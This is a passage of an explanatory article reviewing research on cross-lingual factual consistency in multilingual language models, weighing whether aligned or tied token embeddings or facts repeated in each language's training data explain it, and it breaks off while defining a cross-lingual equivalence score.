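# Why language models answer factual questions consistently across languages: similar token embeddings or facts repeated in each language

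## What it means for a model to know a fact in two languages

A multilingual language model learns to predict text in many languages and can then answer questions in them, but its answer to a factual question often depends on the language of the question. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models correctly answered "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic which country the artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but got it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that inconsistent answers have shifted to harder tasks as models improved, and that they are more common for rarer information. Accuracy also differs between languages that are less distant from each other. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah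 (2026) put the same 3,300 quiz questions to 30 freely downloadable models in six European languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. Average accuracy ranged from 45% in Dutch to 51% in English and French.

Researchers disagree about what makes a model answer consistently across languages. Some think facts carry over once a word and its translation have similar representations inside the model. If the model represents the Greek word for "Berlin" much as it represents the English one, it should be able to use in Greek what it learned about Berlin from English text. Others think similarity is not enough, and that a model answers consistently in distant languages mainly because its training data stated the fact in each of them. If the first group is right, a developer who wants a model to know more in Persian should work on making its Persian and English representations more similar. If the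 second group is right, the developer needs Persian text that contains the facts. Part of the disagreement, though, comes from researchers using the words "similar", "know" and "transfer" to mean different things in different papers.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

Before a model sees any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) gives the example of BERT, an early Google model, whose tokenizer cuts "chopsticks" into "chop", "stick" and "s". The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In the smaller of two models that Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained for *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the vocabulary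 for a pair of languages has 65,536 tokens and each embedding has 960 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in 960-dimensional space.

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. The model passes it through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text. The result at each layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. So "bank" has one embedding but different hidden states in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

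Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes a very large body of text in batches, and after each batch the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the embeddings and the numbers inside the layers) to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. The model learns facts in the same way, so after training on enough text about Johann Sebastian Bach, it will complete "Bach was born in the city of" with "Eisenach". The procedure doesn't label which tokens are translations of each other.

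Languages with a common alphabet usually share some tokens, so a name such as "Berlin" may be the same token in English and German text. English and Persian share almost no vocabulary, as Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. The Persian and English names for Tehran therefore have separate embeddings, and the model has to learn any connection between them during training.

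### Three meanings of "similar embeddings"

This toy example uses invented two-dimensional positions for three English words and their French translations, with the French words placed in three different ways.

| English word | French word | French with the same geometry only | French aligned with English | French tied to English in the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast (4, 1) | rapide | (−4, −1) | (4.2, 1.1) | (4, 0.5) |
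| slow (4, 3) | lent | (−4, −3) | (4.1, 3.2) | (4, 3.5) |
| cucumber (1, 1) | concombre | (−1, −1) | (0.9, 1.2) | (1, 2) |

In the first arrangement, the two vocabularies have the same geometry. "Fast" lies 2 units from "slow" and 3 from "cucumber", and "rapide" lies the same distances from "lent" and "concombre". Rotating one set of words by 180 degrees would place each word on its translation. But the model doesn't apply this rotation, so the French word nearest to "fast" is "concombre".

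Similar geometry across two languages does not by itself show that facts pass between them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language, using a score for how closely the internal pattern of one model's representation space matches that of another's. On last-layer hidden states, English and Spanish scored 0.83 for matched words and 0.26 when the words were shuffled; English and Arabic scored 0.60 and 0.21. These models never trained together, so no fact can have passed between them.

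In the second arrangement the embeddings are aligned, so each word lies close to its translation. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the origin, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) distinguishes weak from strong alignment. Weak alignment requires a word's nearest neighbour in the other language to be its translation. Strong alignment also requires that no unrelated word in its own language lie nearer than the translation. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) illustrates strong alignment with the same words used here, where "rapide" must be closer to "fast" than either "slow" or "lent" is. Hämmerl and colleagues warn that in some models nearly all pairs of words have a high cosine similarity,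 so a raw figure means little until the average is subtracted. They also note that two hidden states can differ a good deal overall but agree in the few directions that matter for a task, and a single similarity figure will miss this.

Gaber and colleagues trained one model on two copies of English with separate token numbers, then measured common geometry and alignment separately. On a scale where 0 is the result expected from random matching and 1 means identical spaces, the two copies scored 0.68 for overall geometry and 0.01 for alignment, the closeness of matching tokens. A researcher could truthfully describe the model's embeddings as very similar or not similar at all, depending on the measure.

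In the third arrangement the embeddings are tied, meaning that they share parameters. The embeddings of "fast" and "rapide" both start with a 4, which the model stores only once. If training on an English sentence changes it to 4.3, the embedding of "rapide" changes too, although no French text was involved. Aligned embeddings share no parameters, so an English sentence that changes "fast" doesn't change "rapide", and the two stay close only if training happens to keep them close.

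Gaber and colleagues define partial tying by a sharing rate *p*. In embeddings of *d* numbers, each pair of tokens shares the first *p* × *d* numbers (rounded down) and keeps the rest separate. The table shows *p* = 50%. At that rate, their 960-number embeddings leave 480 numbers separate for each token. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) uses partial tying to add tokens for new languages to an existing model. By default, it takes 87.5% of each new token's embedding from an English counterpart, which cuts the expanded model from 10.42 to 7.69 billion parameters.

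The claim that "similar embeddings are enough" is therefore three claims. The one about common geometry sets the weakest condition and is the least plausible, while the one about tied embeddings is nearly the same as saying that the two languages use the same words.

### Accuracy, consistency, transfer and shared representation

"Knowing a fact in two languages" is just as ambiguous. The simplest reading is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in each language. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the model gets the same facts right in each language. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested four models of seven billion parameters in 13 languages. On average, a model answered 42.5% of the facts correctly in at least one language, 27.6% in its best language, and 11.8% in a typical one. Some of the gap between 42.5% and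 27.6% may be luck, since a model gets 13 chances to answer each question correctly, but luck seems unlikely to explain all of it.

We also can't tell from accuracy where a right answer came from. Oji and colleagues list three ways a model trained on English and then on Persian could answer correctly in Persian. It may carry the fact over from English text, have learned it from Persian text, or guess from shallow cues, such as a Persian-sounding name that suggests an Iranian city. Their questions offer five candidate answers, so blind guessing should score 20%. A model trained only on English scored 26.0% on the Persian questions, even though the wrong answers were chosen to be plausible.

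Consistency means giving the same answer in both languages, right or wrong. Qi and colleagues show the multilingual model BLOOM-3b completing a sentence with the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, which their definition counts as fully consistent. A model can therefore score high on consistency by repeating the same mistakes. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, measured consistency within a single language by comparing a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question. The multilingual version of BERT gave matching answers to 53% of paraphrase pairs in English and 52% in Japanese. But its accuracy was 35% in English and 15% in Japanese, and part of the Japanese agreement came from the model predicting the same frequent word regardless of phrasing.

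If a model changes its answer to nearly half of all paraphrase pairs in English, then rewording alone could explain some of its disagreement between English and Greek. Chance variation adds to that disagreement. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports that answers vary from one run to the next, and significantly more so in languages with little training data. Modern models are presumably less sensitive to rewording than BERT, but consistency within one language is still the right baseline for consistency across languages, and many cross-lingual studies do not report it.

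Transfer of a fact is recall in one language of something the model learned only in another. Because this depends on how the model learned the fact, testing the finished model cannot establish transfer without some knowledge of the training data. Papers also use the word for other measures. One is the fraction of the facts a model gets right in English that it also gets right in the second language. Oji and colleagues, following earlier work, call this fraction "Transfer", but Ifergan and colleagues treat it as a measure of consistency. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) does too, and prefers it because it gives a model no credit for agreeing with itself when it is wrong in both languages. Aggarwal and colleagues' "Knowledge Transferability Score" instead compares a model's average error on questions about a country in that country's language with its average error in other languages. The score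 is at its maximum of 1 whenever the two averages are equal, even if the model is wrong most of the time.

Shared representation means that one internal store of a fact serves several languages. The standard test is to change the fact in one language and see how far the change spreads to others. Qi and colleagues altered the parameters of BLOOM-3b so that, when asked in English, it would answer that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. Before the edit, the model favoured Apple in both Spanish and Greek. After it, Microsoft's share of the two companies' combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.88 in Spanish, but only from 0.01 to 0.09 in Greek. The model seems to have stored the fact in a form that English and Spanish shared and Greek mostly did not use.

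Ifergan and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale, with 500 known facts per language and three editing methods. In BLOOM, for pairs of languages with different scripts, a fact known in one language was also known in the other 36% of the time on average. An edit made in one language carried over to the other 8.4% of the time. So the test did not detect sharing behind most of the agreement between those languages.

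An edit that spreads to other languages is good evidence of a common store, but an edit that fails to spread is weaker evidence of separate stores, because it may have changed only the path by which an English question reaches the fact. Results from the three methods did correlate at 0.87, so a quirk of any one method is unlikely to explain them.

### RankC, a measure of consistency

Checking only whether a model's top answers match in two languages ignores how it ranks the remaining candidates, which may be in much the same order or a completely different one. Qi and colleagues designed a consistency measure, RankC, that compares the whole rankings, regardless of which answer is correct. They applied it to questions with identical content in every language, partly to see which properties of a language pair, such as vocabulary overlap, correlate with high consistency.

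Suppose a question has *N* candidate answers. The model ranks them once in each language, from most to least probable. For each position *j*, let P@j be the fraction of the top *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The consistency of the question is a weighted average of these fractions:

$$\text{consist} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

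RankC for a pair of languages is the average of this quantity over all questions. The weights add up to 1, and each is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking counts most.

Qi and colleagues work through a case with three candidates for the original language of the film *The Godfather*. In English the model ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. In Spanish it ranks Italian first, then Russian, then English. The top answers match, so P@1 is 1. The top two have only Italian in common, so P@2 is 1/2. The top three contain the same candidates, so P@3 is 1. With three candidates the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result is

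0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88.

The film's original language is English. The model is wrong in both languages and scores 0.88, exactly as the measure intends.

With ten candidates per question, roughly the average in their data, a model whose top answers always match scores at least 63%, because the first weight is 0.63. Two random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, because the expected value of P@j is then *j*/10 and the weighted average of *j* is about 1.6. BLOOM-3b averaged 25% over all pairs of 17 languages, which is closer to the random score than to the 63% minimum for matching top answers.

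Oji and colleagues also report a "RankC", but they describe it as a Spearman rank correlation, a different statistic that gives no extra weight to the top of the list, so the two papers' RankC figures are not comparable. For the *Godfather* rankings, the Spearman correlation is 0.5.

### How two languages can agree with nothing shared

A study may find that a model gets the same facts right in English and Greek more often than chance would predict. That would not show that the model uses shared knowledge to answer in both languages, as an invented example illustrates.

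Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly in English and 60% in Greek. If success in one language were independent of success in the other, the model would answer 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the questions correctly in both. Now suppose that half of the questions are about famous facts and half are about obscure ones, and that success in the two languages is still independent within each half.

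| Facts | Right in English | Right in Greek | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous half | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Obscure half | 45% | 30% | 13.5% |
| All | 70% | 60% | 49.5% |

The averages have not changed, but the model now answers 49.5% of the facts correctly in both languages. The extra 7.5 points arise only because facts that are easy in English tend to be easy in Greek. No knowledge passed between the languages, and the model has no shared store of facts.

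Conditional measures have the same weakness, and the effect on them looks larger. This imaginary model gets 71% of facts right in Greek when it gets them right in English (49.5 out of 70), but 35% when it gets them wrong in English (10.5 out of 30). A reader who saw only this 36-point gap would probably take it for strong evidence of transfer.

Real facts do differ in this way. The globally known subjects in Oji and colleagues' questions had a median of about 196,000 mentions in the English training text and 35,000 in the Persian, so a model has many chances to learn about them in each language. They also found a small gap like the invented one. A model that had trained only on Persian correctly answered 39.0% of the Persian questions that it also got right in English, and 33.0% of those it got wrong in English, though it had no English training text to carry anything over from.

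Grouping facts by fame and comparing within each group would help, but only as far as the groups capture everything that makes a fact easy. Even complete overlap would not show that the two languages share one store of facts. A model that answered correctly in English on every fact it knew in Greek might have a shared store, or it might have learned each fact twice, from text in each language. Researchers have to intervene to tell these apart. They can edit a fact and follow the change, or delete it from the training text in one language. They can also invent facts and control how often each appears in training in each language. Gaber and colleagues did this for their cross-lingual equivalence score, which expresses the value of training on a fact in another language as a percentage of the value of training on it in the language of the question.

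## The case that aligned representations are enough

Suppose a model has learned from English text that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Some of its parameters move the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" towards "Ottawa". These parameters apply the same arithmetic to a hidden state whichever language it came from. If the Greek words for "the capital of Canada" produce nearly the same hidden state, the parameters will move it in nearly the same direction. The model will then recall in Greek a fact it never read in Greek, and it only has to write the city's name in Greek letters.

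On this view, a model that answers wrongly in Greek may still have stored the fact. It may fail to match the Greek name of Canada to the English one before recall, or fail to turn "Ottawa" into Greek afterwards. Another argument for this view is that storing a separate copy of every fact for every language would use up parameters, so training should favour a single copy.

A theory that allows failures both before and after recall can explain away many results that seem to contradict it. The theory would be less plausible if a model matched the English and Greek names, answered correctly in English, and still got the Greek question wrong.

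### Common structure without common tokens

The idea gained ground between 2019 and 2021 through experiments on encoders, which are models such as BERT that learn by filling in hidden words and are mostly used to classify or label text. Researchers had noticed that multilingual BERT could learn a task from English examples and then do it in other languages. A common explanation was that languages share some tokens, such as numbers and names, and that these help align the representations of the languages' other tokens.

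In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained encoders on pairs of languages, labelling every token by language so that the two vocabularies shared nothing. They taught each encoder, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy in French, Russian and Chinese was on average only 1.1 points lower than with a shared vocabulary. Sharing layers mattered much more. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points when each language had its own embeddings and its own parameters in the first six of eight layers, and in Russian and Chinese it was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues suggested that models save capacity by giving texts with similar meanings similar representations.

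Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, transferred a model between languages without joint training. They trained an encoder on English, froze its layers, and trained only new embeddings on text in a second language. They then trained the model on the sentence-judging task in English and swapped in the second language's embeddings. Averaged over 15 languages, accuracy was 67.8%, against 71.1% for models trained on both languages from the start. Two refinements raised the 67.8% to 70.0%. So layers trained only on English could process Greek or Chinese well once the new embeddings represented words in a form those layers could use.

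This doesn't work as well on a model that is already multilingual. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) tried the same recipe on XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, and the resulting model did much worse than the unmodified one in every experiment. The paper's explanation is that different languages, or at least different scripts, occupy different regions of XLM-R's embedding space, and randomly initialized embeddings don't reach the right region.

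Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, looked for the layers of multilingual BERT that align languages. They replaced the parameters of two layers at a time with random numbers, then trained the model to parse English sentences. Randomizing the bottom two layers lowered parsing scores by 1 point in English and by almost 16 points on average in other languages. Randomizing the top two made almost no difference in English and slightly raised scores in other languages. They concluded that the lower layers align languages and the upper layers do the task without regard to language. The similarity of hidden states across languages also correlated with how well a task transferred, at 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for labelling parts of speech, and 0.47 for finding names. The lower correlation for names is a worry here, because factual questions are mostly about names.

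None of these experiments tested factual recall. A model can parse a sentence about Bach, or detect that it contradicts another sentence, without having learned where Bach was born.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a single rotation between the hidden states of an English model and a German model that were trained separately. The researchers then took a hidden state from the English model as it completed a sentence about a capital city, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model during a similar sentence. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer. So layers trained on one language can use a correctly aligned hidden state from a model trained on another. But the German model may have learned the same capitals from German text, in which case the inserted state only had to select which capital the model named.

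### Merging words of similar meaning

If alignment is what matters, a model shouldn't need separate embeddings for "tomato" and "tomate". *Tomato, Tomato, Tomate* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) grouped multilingual BERT's tokens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It then fully tied the embeddings in each group by replacing them all with their average.

The tests included five tasks covering 30 languages. With 10% as many embeddings and no retraining of the main model to adapt to them, the model kept over 90% of its original performance on the four classification tasks. With some further pretraining, 5% was enough. Searching for relevant passages was more sensitive to the reduction, and needed 20% of the embeddings to keep 85% of the original performance. Keeping only the first tokens in the vocabulary worked about as well at 40%, but performance fell sharply below that. Three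 other multilingual encoders showed a similar trend.

The method also lost distinctions that factual questions depend on. One group contained numbers from 60 to 100, and others put "at" with "on" and "heavy" with "hard". A model that can't distinguish 64 from 78 may still classify a sentence correctly, but it can't give someone's birth year. One task was question answering, but it supplied a passage containing the answer. Zhang and colleagues worked only with encoders, because a model that writes text has to choose a particular word, and a merged token doesn't specify one. Their result is good evidence that much of language understanding is possible with only coarse meanings common to many languages, but it provides little evidence about recall.

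### Aligning words before pretraining

In *PreAlign*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested recall with invented facts, each linking two made-up entities by a relation such as "godparent". They trained the model on these facts only in English. To test it in another language, they compared the probability it gave the correct statement with the probabilities it gave three false ones, in which a random name replaced the right one, so guessing would score 25%.

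Their method has two parts. Before pretraining, they used GPT-4 to translate every word that appears more than 20 times in the English text, including names. They then trained the model briefly to give each word and its translations similar representations, and other words different ones, at every layer as well as in the embeddings. This stage used about 5% as much data as pretraining. During pretraining itself, they replaced 5% of the words in the model's input with translations, to keep the alignment from fading. (The model still only had to predict words in the original language, which stops it from mixing scripts when it writes.)

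The first tests used cloned English. A model with 150 million parameters, not counting embeddings, trained on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens of the clone. Ordinary joint training gave these results:

- On the sentence-judging task, taught only in English, it scored 79.8% in English and 74.9% in the clone.
- On the invented facts, it scored 26.5% in the clone, barely better than guessing.

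So skills transferred and facts did not, which is why the encoder studies can't settle the question. With PreAlign, the score on invented facts rose to 90.3%. (One sentence in the paper gives 64.6%, but its tables consistently give 90.3%.)

Most of the gain came from the alignment before pretraining, which gave 85.7% by itself. Replacing words without this alignment gave only 30.2%. Aligning just the most frequent quarter of words before pretraining still gave 80.2%.

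Timing mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues applied the same kind of alignment during pretraining, the score stayed at 26.5%, and applying it afterwards gave 28.4%. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view, because if the model stores a fact once and only needs the clone's words to be in the right place, moving them there later should work too. The late alignment may have been too weak. It's also possible that a model has to process both languages the same way while learning a fact, and otherwise stores the fact in a form it can retrieve only in English.

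The same method helped with real languages in models of three sizes. The table compares accuracy on the invented facts under ordinary joint training and under PreAlign.

| Model size | Chinese | German | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.2% → 53.1% | 25.1% → 57.2% | 26.8% → 51.6% | 26.3% → 55.5% |
| 400 million | 37.8% → 63.8% | 39.5% → 66.5% | 36.1% → 64.7% | 37.7% → 63.6% |
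| 1.3 billion | 49.6% → 71.1% | 44.1% → 73.9% | 45.5% → 72.7% | 48.0% → 72.5% |

With ordinary training, accuracy rises with model size, from chance to nearly 50%. Li and colleagues inferred from these figures that alignment emerges by itself in larger models. That would support the case for aligned representations, since today's models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested. But similarity and accuracy don't always rise together. In the small cloned-English model, ordinary training also made the embeddings of matching words more similar over time, yet recall stayed near chance. Size also didn't close the gap between ordinary training and PreAlign, which added about 28 points on average to the smallest model's accuracy and about 26 to the largest's.

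### A common concept space inside the model

Large models have had no such treatment. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examines where recall goes wrong in two models. One is LLaMA2, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, trained on text that was about 90% English. The other is a small version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters, trained on a more even mix of languages.

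They needed questions that end where the answer begins, because these models generate text from left to right and can't fill a gap mid-sentence. So they reworked the facts that Qi and colleagues had used into a new data set, KLAR, with 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as capital, continent and native language. A typical prompt is "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They left out relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another. They also required the whole answer to be right. Many earlier studies checked only the first token, which would confuse South America with Antarctica in Chinese because the two names begin with the same token.

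The logit lens applies the model's final step to the hidden state at each layer, as though that layer were the last. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at every layer. In LLaMA2, the right answer starts to climb the ranking at around layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, the English answer falls back while the answer in the question's language keeps climbing. BLOOM goes through the same phases at different layers.

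Hidden states for the same question in two languages were also very similar in the middle layers, with cosine similarity peaking at about 0.8. The prompt format alone could explain this, because every prompt ends with "The answer is:", so Wang and colleagues also compared questions about different facts. In LLaMA2, similarity dropped at around layer 9 for questions about different relations, and from layer 12 for questions about the same relation but different subjects. Only questions about the same fact stayed similar until layer 28. The model seems to work out first the relation and then the answer in a "concept space" that is largely independent of the question's language, and to switch to that language at the end.

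When the final answer was wrong, the right answer also rose in the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it only in the last layers. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in English partway through its layers and then wrote "Toronto" in Chinese. *PolyFact* (2026), which trains models for consistency, found the same pattern in its starting model before that training, where the English answer ranked high in the later layers and the answer in the target language ranked low. We can't tell from either finding how many wrong answers arise this way, because the curves for wrong answers in Wang and colleagues are averages and the individual cases are examples.

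If the last layers spoil good answers, then skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues approximated what the last layers do when the answer is right with a linear function,

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b,$$

where *h<sub>n</sub>* is the hidden state at layer *n* and *h<sub>N</sub>* the one at the final layer. They estimated *W* and *b* for each language from 25 correctly answered questions per relation, and then used the function in place of the last layers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Consistency rose by 5 and 6 points.

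Most of the shortcut's benefit seems to come from something other than repairing the language switch, because English improved as well, and LLaMA2 hardly needs to switch languages to answer in English. Its English accuracy rose by 3.7 points, compared with an average of 4.7 in the other eleven languages. In BLOOM, English gained 11.4 points and the other six languages averaged 7.9. The shortcut's position also suggests this, since in LLaMA2 it replaces the layers after layer 30, when the switch has already been under way for two layers. Wang and colleagues also tuned one setting separately for each language to maximize accuracy, and scored the method on all of KLAR, including the facts they had used to fit it, which probably inflates the figures.

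### Matching names across languages

The late switch is only one of the two places where an aligned model could fail. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines both, using KLAR and 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Each model translated the subject and object of every fact (Canada and Ottawa, for example) between each of 136 pairs of languages, with three worked examples in the prompt. A pair's alignment score is the share of names the model translates correctly. This measures alignment by what the model can do with it, which is arguably better than measuring the cosine similarity of hidden states. But the score also depends on anything else that makes a name easy to translate.

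Consistency here is the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. In every model, consistency correlated with alignment across the 136 language pairs, with correlations above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. Consistency was also almost never higher than object alignment. This is close to automatic, since a model that can't write "Ottawa" in Greek will fail both the translation and the factual question.

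Liu and colleagues then examined individual facts. They counted a fact as aligned for a pair of languages if the model could translate its subject or object in at least one direction. In the Gemma and Qwen models, over 99% of the facts that a model got right in both languages were aligned. But in the largest Gemma model, over 99% of all facts were aligned, so such a high figure was almost inevitable. The result for unaligned facts is more informative. Models got fewer than 10% of these right in both languages. However, names that a model can't translate in either direction tend to be obscure, and the model would probably do badly on obscure facts anyway.

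The same figures show that alignment, at least as measured by this lenient test, isn't sufficient. The largest Gemma model got 64% of facts right in both languages, with a consistency of 0.78, which implies that it got roughly 18% right in exactly one language. Nearly all of that 18% were aligned. A defender of the view can reply that translating a name when asked to is easier than matching it while answering a question about something else.

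Tests of two prompt changes support this reply. SUBSUB replaces the subject's name with its English name, so a Japanese question about the capital of France contains the word "France" in Latin letters. SUBINJ keeps the Japanese name and adds the English one in brackets after it. If models already matched the names reliably, neither change should help, but both nearly always helped, SUBINJ more than SUBSUB.

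| Model | Accuracy: original | SUBSUB | SUBINJ | Consistency: original | SUBSUB | SUBINJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| OLMo, 13 billion | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The gains were largest in the bigger OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, and were especially large for languages in non-Latin scripts, where the name's spelling doesn't help the model. In the multilingual families, the gains shrank as models grew, presumably because larger models match more names without help. Liu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to several of the models and found that when the prompt included the English name, the right answer ranked higher in several languages at once in the middle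 and later layers.

### Facts the models had already read in several languages

We would expect most of these results even if a model answers consistently mainly because its training data repeated the fact in each language. A model trained on a lot of Spanish and little Greek will translate Spanish names better than Greek ones, and it will also have seen more facts in Spanish. Alignment and consistency would then rise and fall together across language pairs, even if the model never transferred a fact from one language to another.

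The way these studies measure consistency makes this worse. They divide the share of facts a model gets right in both languages by the share it gets right in at least one. Suppose success in one language is independent of success in the other. A model that gets 90% of facts right in each language will get 81% right in both and 99% right in at least one, so its consistency is 0.82. If it gets 50% right in each, its consistency is only 0.33. Higher accuracy alone raises the measure, so any pair of well-documented languages will score high.

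KLAR also contains many facts that probably appear often in a model's training data. More than half of its 2,619 facts are about capitals, official languages or continents, which an encyclopedia in any language will state. According to *Skill Issue* (2026), earlier work often found that seemingly consistent knowledge is stored twice, as in the editing tests by Ifergan and colleagues. When Oji and colleagues removed the Persian text that mentioned the subjects of their questions, they found little transfer from English.

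The same objection applies to the concept space. A model could learn that Ottawa is the capital of Canada once from English and once from Chinese, store the two copies in different parameters, and still represent "Ottawa" the same way both times. The logit lens would show the answer in a common form but not which text the model learned it from. The cases where LLaMA2 has the right answer in English and then writes a wrong one in Chinese are better evidence, because if the model had learned the fact separately from Chinese text, it should have written it correctly in Chinese. These cases suggest that the model can draw on what it learned in English when asked a question in Chinese.

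Part of the objection doesn't apply to the two repairs, the linear shortcut and SUBINJ. Neither changes the training data, so when one of them corrects a wrong answer, the model must already have had the knowledge in some form. That rules out a missing fact as the cause of those errors, but it doesn't show which language the knowledge came from. Japanese text also often gives foreign names in Latin letters, so "France" in brackets may be a second cue to something the model learned from Japanese. OLMo is the most convincing case because it was trained mainly on English and probably learned most of these facts in English.

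PreAlign avoids the problem of repeated facts completely on cloned English, because the facts appeared only in the English training text. Word replacement could have put some of the clone's words into sentences that state the facts, but the version without it still scored 85.7%. Gaber and colleagues got a similar result with their two copies of English. The cross-lingual equivalence score was 78.6% with identical starting embeddings and about zero without them. For Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian, Li and colleagues report only the full method, which includes word replacement, so the separate contribution of alignment is less certain in those languages.

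## The case that similar embeddings are not enough

Li and colleagues trained a small model in the ordinary way on English and a clone of English that differed only in its tokens. The model recalled almost none of its English facts in the clone. If training favoured a single store for each fact, that store should be easiest to build for two languages this alike. To examine the failure, Gaber and colleagues measured how much reading a fact in one copy of English helped a model answer a question about it in the other. They then compared the result with several measures of how similar the two copies' embeddings had become.

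### Two copies of English

English and Greek differ in script, grammar and subject matter, and any of these differences could stop a model from using a fact learned in one language to answer in the other. Gaber and colleagues removed them all by training models on English text with half of it encoded in a second set of token numbers. The tokenizer splits both halves the same way but adds 65,536 to every token number in the second, so token 5,210 becomes token 70,746. Each token and its counterpart start with unrelated random embeddings, and no document mixes the two sets, so the model can learn which tokens correspond only from how they are used.

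The smaller model has 360 million parameters and trained on about 7.2 billion tokens. The larger has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens. For both models, half of the tokens came from each copy.

A clone of English should be the easiest second language a model could have, so Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, treat results on clones as a rough upper limit for real languages. If a model can't apply what it learned in one copy of English to another, it probably can't do so with French. They add that the limit holds only for languages with no tokens in common, since shared tokens could make a real pair easier than a cloned one.

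### Facts with a known number of exposures

Testing whether a fact transferred from one copy to the other requires knowing how often it appeared in the training text for each, so Gaber and colleagues invented 2,048 facts. They wrote 64 templates by hand and had a language model produce 32 facts from each, mostly about things with made-up names. One such fact is that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. A second language model then wrote 200 to 300 short texts per fact in the style of blog posts, news items, advertisements or forum replies. These texts averaged about 20 tokens, and each stated or implied the fact in different words.

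Five multiple-choice questions test each fact, and none of the questions appears in the training text. The question about Arqous offers celery, carrot, parsley and spinach, so a model that has learned only that Arqous comes from a vegetable can't pick the right answer.

The facts fall into 16 groups of 128. Each group has its own pair of target exposures, one for each copy, chosen from 0, 20, 100 and 1,000. The facts in one group never appear in training, and each fact in another appears about 1,000 times in the first copy and never in the second. Because the procedure inserts the texts at random, actual counts vary around the targets. In one run that the researchers checked, facts with a target of 20 appeared 20.6 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

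Gaber and colleagues first checked that models could learn these facts in a single language. Accuracy in English rose from 34% for facts absent from training to 96% for the most frequent ones. Most of the increase came in the first 300 exposures to a fact, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000.

### The value of reading a fact in the other copy

Call the two copies A and B. For each fact, let *N<sub>A</sub>* and *N<sub>B</sub>* be the number of exposures in each copy, and let acc<sub>A</sub> be the model's accuracy on the questions in copy A. Gaber and colleagues fit a straight-line relationship across all the facts:

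$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here α is the accuracy on facts the model never read, β<sub>A</sub> is the accuracy gained from each exposure in A, and β<sub>B</sub> is the accuracy gained, still on questions in A, from each exposure in B. The cross-lingual equivalence score from B to A is

$$100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

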